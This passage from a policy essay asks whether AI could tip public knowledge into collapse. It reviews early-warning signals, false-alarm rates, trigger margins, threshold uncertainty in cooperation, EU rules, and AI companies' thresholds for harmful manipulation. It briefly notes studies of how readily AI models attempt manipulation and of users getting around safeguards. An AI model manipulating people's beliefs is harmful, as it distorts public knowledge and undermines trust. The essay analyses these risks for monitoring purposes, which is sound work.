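*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) is a test on honeybees that does include survivors. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, so an unsteady temperature might reveal a failing colony. The study first showed that standard colony models do contain a tipping point, though not a fold, and that recovery should slow as the tipping point approaches. However, no lasting signal appeared in a simulated year at any sampling rate, and in 27-year simulations the signal took more than four years to emerge.

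The team then examined ten real hives in northern Italy, five of which were heavily infested with mites and collapsed. They scored each indicator by how well it distinguished the hives that collapsed from the healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53, correlation 0.38, and the plain average temperature 0.66. With daily averages, variance scored 0.32, so it tended to rise more consistently in the hives that survived. Ten hives is a small sample, but the signals favored by the theory did worse than average temperature.

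Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose 1,000 institutions are under watch, ten will collapse within a year, and an indicator performs as well as the Reddit algorithm. It catches five of the ten and raises about 36 false alarms among the other 990, so only about one alarm in eight is real. The indicator could still be worthwhile if alarms are easy to investigate, but not if each one leads to emergency powers over the press.

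Ordinary events can trigger alarms too. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) notes that successive tweets become more alike as a holiday or scheduled event approaches, which looks like critical slowing down. It also warns that failed predictions of catastrophe, such as mass famine, have made the public mistrustful. False alarms about epistemic harm are unusually damaging in this respect because they reduce some of the trust they are meant to protect.

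Unlike lakes, people react to warnings. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Physics* that people change their behaviour when they learn of predictions about it. A published warning that depositors are about to run from a bank gives them a reason to run. A warning can also prevent the harm, for example by prompting an institution under suspicion to publish its evidence, but then nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

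### Indicators tied to a mechanism

Generic signals appeal to researchers because they require no knowledge of how a system works. When the possible mechanisms are known, measuring each one may be better. No one has yet validated such indicators for public knowledge. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a paper on whether science could suddenly lose its social standing, notes the same gap for science and argues that researchers must build and test warning indicators for it instead of assuming that they exist. Four candidate indicators cover most of the mechanisms by which AI might cause a fold.

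| Indicator | Mechanism it tracks | Sign of trouble | What would mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a false claim | Loss of the ability to recover from errors | Corrections take longer for similar claims | Easier claims, deleted posts, people losing interest |
| Willingness to pay for verification | Doubt that drives out genuine evidence | People stop paying although fakes are common | Cheaper checking, or people who assume everything is genuine |
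| Human contributions to shared archives | Shrinking general knowledge stock | Fewer solutions to new problems | Migration to private chats, undetected AI text |
| Gap between professed trust and private behaviour | Hidden doubt | People praise an institution but avoid relying on it | Laws, prices and access |

The time taken to correct a false rumour is the closest equivalent of the recovery rate in the fold equation. Scheffer and colleagues considered recovery after a small test shock the most direct indicator, though impractical to measure in most natural systems. In public life, false rumours supply the shocks without any experiment. Measuring correction times is also useful because a system still recovering from one shock may not withstand the next, according to *Resilience* (2026), a study of how systems break down and recover.

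To measure how quickly false beliefs fade, researchers could pick clearly false claims and record how long the share of people who believe each one takes to halve. This needs far less data than measuring the correlation between surveys. If the standard deviation of halving times is about equal to their average, the average for 20 claims from a safe period and the average for 20 from a period near the fold would differ by about five standard errors, compared with two for 40 years of annual polls.

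Correction speeds can be compared only if the claims are comparable, because fact-checkers who choose easy targets will seem to be getting faster. A rumour may also fade while people still believe it, because a platform has deleted the posts or people are bored with it. In the Reddit game, the share of attacked pixels that returned to normal within five minutes, a rough measure of correction speed, did no better than variance as a warning signal on its own.

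Researchers could test whether people still value genuine evidence by asking how much they would pay to verify it, but they would also have to ask how common people think fakes are, because a trusting public and a cynical one could give the same answer. Suppose a researcher shows people a video, offers £10 for judging correctly whether it is genuine, and asks how much of that sum they would give up to learn the answer first. Someone who can't tell by looking, and who thinks that 20% of videos are fake, will guess "genuine" and expect to be right 80% of the time, so the answer is worth £2 to her. If she thinks 50% are fake, it is worth £5. If she thinks 80% are fake, she will guess "fake" instead, and the answer is worth £2 again.

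Spending on verification is also an ambiguous signal, because it may rise when people value genuine evidence more or when fakes force them to check what they used to accept. Counting the reporters and witnesses who stop supplying evidence would measure the lemons mechanism more directly than tracking how much audiences pay.

Human contributions to shared archives could serve as a warning signal, and archives such as Stack Overflow have records going back years. In the knowledge-stock model, contributions drop as soon as AI improves, but the stock of knowledge they maintain shrinks slowly, so the drop would give a long warning. However, a drop may only mean that beginners are asking fewer questions or that people have moved to private chats, as may be true of Stack Overflow. Researchers would also have to exclude AI-written posts.

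In Eastern Europe before 1989, the useful measure would have been the gap between what people said they believed and what they did. Sobkowicz describes a similar gap in science. People in wealthy democracies express high trust in research as a whole, but some groups refuse to follow particular scientific advice. Researchers could ask people whether they trust official health advice and, with their consent, compare their answers with whether they follow it.

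The comparison fails when something other than trust determines behaviour. For example, a mandate can keep vaccination high among people who distrust the vaccine. A gap is most worrying when people have a reason to hide their doubts, such as fear of losing a job.

All four become less reliable once somebody's career or funding depends on them. Sobkowicz cites the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and his example is research grants, almost all of which end with a report of success. An agency that has to correct rumours within two days will choose rumours that it can correct in that time. He also stresses that science, unlike a lake or a beehive, has opponents who choose where to attack. An operator who knows that a government measures how long its corrections take could flood the public with falsehoods that are easy to refute, so that recovery seems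 to be speeding up while a more damaging rumour spreads.

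## What monitoring should look like when the shape is unknown

If collapses of trust are rare, about seven in eight alarms would be false even from an early-warning indicator as good as the best one tested on Reddit. Governments, companies and researchers still have to decide what to measure, how often, and who responds. The right choices depend on whether the harm is gradual or has a tipping point, but some arrangements are worth having either way.

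### Preparing for each shape

Gradual harm is easy to miss because no single year looks alarming. Detecting it takes comparable measurements over many years, which mainly means asking the same question of the same kind of people in the same way. Gallup and Pew asked about trust in the news in the same month, and their questions gave such different results that switching from one wording to the other could hide most of a 50-year decline.

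Monitoring for gradual harm should also include cumulative limits, which cap the total change since a fixed starting point. Suppose a chatbot company approves any update that raises the share of false claims in its answers by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. After 20 approved updates, the share could be 10 points higher. Under a cumulative limit, the company would compare each update with the original version. A trend review applies the same idea to a society by comparing this year's figures with the oldest ones as well as last year's.

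Guarding against a tipping point requires a safety margin between the level at which people act and the level at which they expect a collapse. It also requires agreement on which readings will start a particular response without a new debate, and the capacity to carry out that response. Japan's health ministry took almost nine years to resume its recommendation of the HPV vaccine. A ministry that had already chosen independent doctors to review vaccine scares, and had promised to follow their findings, could act much sooner.

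Hysteresis makes early action more valuable. In the invented society where people stop checking what they read, a government that acts just before the fold only has to stop the supply of false items from rising, while one that acts just after the fold has to cut that supply by more than two-thirds.

Suppose a measure costs £15 million, and without it a harm costing £10 million a year may begin. If the harm is reversible, a government can wait and, if the harm begins, use the same measure to end it two years later. Waiting then costs £35 million if the harm occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so acting at once is cheaper on average only if the chance of harm is above 43%. If the harm would last 30 years whatever the government did later, waiting costs £300 million if the harm occurs, so acting at once is cheaper on average if the chance is above 5%. A government that considers the two cases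 equally likely should act at once if the chance is above 9%, so it can make a sensible decision without knowing the shape.

### How much room a trigger needs

Suppose a government believes trust will collapse if it falls to 40 on some scale, and that trust is losing 3 points a year. A survey measures trust once a year, the results come out six months later, and the response takes effect 18 months after that. In the worst case, trust drops below the trigger level the day after a survey. The next survey is 12 months away, so 36 months pass before the response takes effect, and trust falls by 9 points in the meantime. The government therefore has to set its trigger at 49 or higher.

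| Arrangement | Wait for a survey | Wait for results | Wait for the response | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 9 points |
| Monthly surveys | 1 month | 6 months | 18 months | 6.25 points |
| Response planned in advance | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 points |
| Monthly surveys, quick results and a planned response | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months | 2 points |

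Planning the response saves slightly more room than surveying 12 times as often.

Nine points is a minimum. If each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 4.2 points, so a one-year fall of 3 points could be chance. A government that waits for another survey to confirm the fall needs 12 points.

The decline may also speed up. In the simplest fold equation, the good steady state is at √m, where m shrinks as pressure on the system grows. If pressure rises steadily and T years remain before the fold, the distance to the fold is proportional to √T. It shrinks slowly at first and then faster and faster, and calculus gives

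T = distance ÷ (2 × current yearly loss).

If the decline ends in a fold, a straight-line forecast gives twice the real time left. With 9 points of room and a loss of 3 points a year, the government would expect to have three years but would actually have 18 months. It needs 18 points of room to have three years before a fold, compared with 9 if the decline is steady. The wider margin sets off the trigger earlier but causes more false alarms.

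All of this assumes the government knows the collapse comes at 40. If experts could say only that it lies between 35 and 45, the margin would have to start from 45. For public knowledge, nobody can give even a range.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold is

Avoiding a tipping point may require restraint from several companies or governments, and each may be tempted to leave it to the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that this temptation grows sharply when the threshold's location is uncertain.

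In one experiment, 500 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each player could give the group up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave too few chips, every member lost €15. In one version, players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the required number after they had decided how many chips to give.

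An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. If the threshold lies somewhere between 145 and 155, each chip in that range raises the chance of avoiding the €15 loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each chip raises the chance by only a twentieth, worth €0.75, and a selfish player won't buy it. A selfish player stops buying when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95).

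| Chips needed | What an expensive chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it completes the total | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

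Cooperation was still in everyone's interest in the last row. If all ten players had given all their chips, each would have ended up €14 better off than if nobody had given any. Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be had no such effect in the earlier research that Barrett and Dannenberg cite.

An AI company considering a limit on automated accounts is in a similar position. It would lose customers, and its rivals may not follow. Unlike anonymous students playing once, companies deal with one another for years and care about their reputations. But they also face more uncertainty than the players did. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments of this kind gave people known probabilities, whereas nobody knows the odds of a tipping point in public knowledge. It also describes research in which people unsure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate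 it and take too much.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes better early-warning signals as a potential way to narrow the uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that such signals can be false, arrive late, or narrow the range too little to change anyone's behaviour. The threshold may also move while people are measuring it. Hurlstone, White and Newell examine this problem for the climate in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*.

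When the threshold is too uncertain to frighten people into cooperating, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Such a penalty makes restraint worthwhile even if nobody can find the threshold.

### What the European Union requires

Two EU laws now carry penalties for ignoring risks to public knowledge. The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, each company must assess the risks its service poses to society, including to public debate and elections. Independent auditors check its compliance every year. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request data that the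 platforms don't publish.

Each yearly assessment covers one platform and comes from the company that runs it, so the assessments are a poor record of what is happening to a society. Access to data may prove more useful because researchers could use it to measure feedback, for example by counting the false posts people share after they stop following reliable sources.

The AI Act covers AI models as well as the products built on them. Makers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under it by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour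 or beliefs" in large populations or in people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a model will reach the next tier. It must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the test, for tests that underestimate the model, and for safeguards that users get around. The margin follows the same reasoning as the 9 points. The company reports on a model before release and, for its most capable models, at least every six months afterwards, and it reviews its approach at least once a year. Most surveys of public trust are less frequent than this.

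The definition of manipulation leaves out a good deal, including the invented references in scientific papers, which nobody intends as a strategy. The deadlines for reporting incidents don't suit gradual harm either, because a slow loss of trust has no date to count from. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

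The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with technical discussions. Rules requiring companies to label deepfakes and tell users when they are talking with a chatbot began to apply the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

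The penalties resemble the enforcement that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend, but they punish companies for neglecting procedures or labels, regardless of the effect on public knowledge. The AI Office may also lack the staff to respond quickly. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting of the chapter wrote that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

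### Thresholds that companies set

Several AI companies have set their own capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would cause severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

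Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and tests later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier assessment. It sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, designed to show that a model may reach that level before the next test. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or lower the alert threshold. As with surveys, the change that could occur between tests is the rate of change multiplied by the delay. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured both how well AI manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it, using human participants and a comparison group without AI.

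Google DeepMind's framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model, partly because it assumes that the harm will have "lower velocity" and that society will be able to defend itself, but it cites no measurements for either claim. Slow harm can still be hard to undo, as in the model where shared knowledge takes 50 periods to halve. Society's defences also include editors, courts and people who check what they read, and epistemic harm weakens these. Still, the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect, gives the framework's assumptions some support. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

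In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

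OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which one it failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it already bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that persuasion was also missing from the company's list of risks for further research.

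OpenAI is right that a laboratory test can't capture the whole risk, since a model that persuades well in a test may get few chances to persuade anyone in ordinary use. Monitoring after release can also work, as it did when OpenAI's investigators stopped the Iranian operation that placed fake stories in news outlets. But these are reasons to add monitoring of society, not to drop the laboratory tests. The criterion about remedies also supports keeping the tests, because a slow harm with hysteresis could well be irremediable.

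OpenAI addressed the risk of harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a California law. The company calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation and prefers monitoring after release. This seems to fall short of the code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks, though the published document is only a summary. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

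A company's capability threshold is a policy line, not a natural tipping point. In the persuasion experiments, the effect rose smoothly with model size and the number of claims, so a threshold at, say, 15 points would not mark any abrupt change. When a model crosses it, the company's duties change, but the public's behaviour does not jump. Companies can also change the threshold or the safeguards attached to it. Google DeepMind may raise an alert threshold if a model that reached it turns out to be far from the critical level, and OpenAI may loosen safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them.

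A society could also pass a tipping point while every model stays below every company's line. Four artificial participants were enough to tip the bell-curve crowd of 100, and they needed no special skill at persuasion. A policy line is still useful because people can agree on it without knowing where the natural threshold is. It is misleading only if they assume everything below it is safe.

### Elections, incidents and surveys

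Some monitoring covers society directly. Under Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, a panel of five senior civil servants is responsible for warning the public during federal election campaigns if an incident, or an accumulation of incidents, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair vote. Because it covers accumulations, the protocol suits gradual harm better than most incident rules do. But the threshold for a warning is high. The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, although a public inquiry later found that foreign states had interfered in both elections without changing which party won.

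Fact-checkers can record smaller incidents. For its report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to grade 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 were substantively misleading and that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, fraud or damage to health. The grading considers repeated exposure to similar claims as well as the direct effect of a single claim. The items weren't a representative sample, so the figures can't show whether the problem is growing. The figures could be the start of a useful series if Full Fact chose items the same way every year.

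Opinion polls have the longest records but say the least about causes.

| Arrangement | What it measures | How often | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act assessments | A service's risks to public debate and elections | Yearly, and before major new features | A platform |
| Digital Services Act data access | Whatever approved researchers study | Project by project | One or more platforms |
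| EU code of practice | Capability for harmful manipulation, and its effects | Before release, then at least every six months for top models | A model |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour | Before first release and after large gains in ability | A model |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Misuse, including influence operations | After release, with no stated interval | A company's products |
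| Canada's election protocol | Threats to a free and fair vote | During federal campaigns | A society |
| Full Fact's grading | Potential harm from individual AI-made items | Once so far, covering 15 months | Incidents in a society |
| Gallup and Pew polls | Stated trust in news and government | Yearly or more often | A society |

None of these arrangements measures exposure to AI and its effects in the same people, so none provides the data for a society-wide dose-response curve. Nor does any routinely measure how long false beliefs last or how much people who stop checking claims mislead others. The cheapest way to fill these gaps would be to survey the same people every month, asking how often they use chatbots for news, whether they believe several recent false claims, and whether they have passed any on. Combined with platform data, the answers could show whether the harm is self-reinforcing.

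### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that alarms about trust can lower trust, as the quiz on AI pictures did among newspaper readers.

One reply is that an alarm need not be public. In the earlier example of 1,000 institutions, the indicator would raise about 41 alarms a year, five of them real. A small team could investigate each one, since there would be less than one a week, and tell the public only when it found something. The indicator's figures should still come out on a fixed schedule, as unemployment figures do, because if unpublished figures leaked, it would look like a cover-up. When officials warn people, they can name the false item and say where to check, so that people doubt that item and not everything.

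A harder objection to answer is that a government could abuse monitoring to punish critics. When mobile internet exposed real corruption, approval of governments fell, and a government that treated falling approval as epistemic harm would have targeted the journalists. Monitoring could also distort its own data, because people who think officials are reading their posts will hide their doubts, as Eastern Europeans did before 1989, and surveys will miss those doubts.

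Several rules would reduce the danger that governments use monitoring for surveillance or censorship. Monitors can measure how fast corrections spread, which doesn't require recording who holds which opinion. Universities or statistics offices can run the monitoring instead of ministries, much as the Digital Services Act lets outside researchers study the platforms. Triggers can release money for verification or require an institution to publish its evidence, and the law can forbid using them to remove lawful speech. A determined government could ignore these rules, so where courts and the press are too weak to stop it, universities or foreign researchers should run the monitoring, even if they can collect less data.

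Precaution can also do harm, since limits on AI advice, labels on AI content and restrictions on chatbots can each leave people worse informed. A government that acted on the mere possibility of a fold could justify restricting almost anything. The EU code endorses both precaution where data are lacking and measures proportionate to the risk, but gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

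Steps that are useful whatever shape the harm takes should come first. The first of these is keeping records, because a gap like the one in Gallup's media polls before 1997 can't be filled later. Planning responses in advance is also useful in every case, and it restricts nobody. Restrictions on AI products need stronger grounds, such as measurements showing enough feedback to produce a fold.
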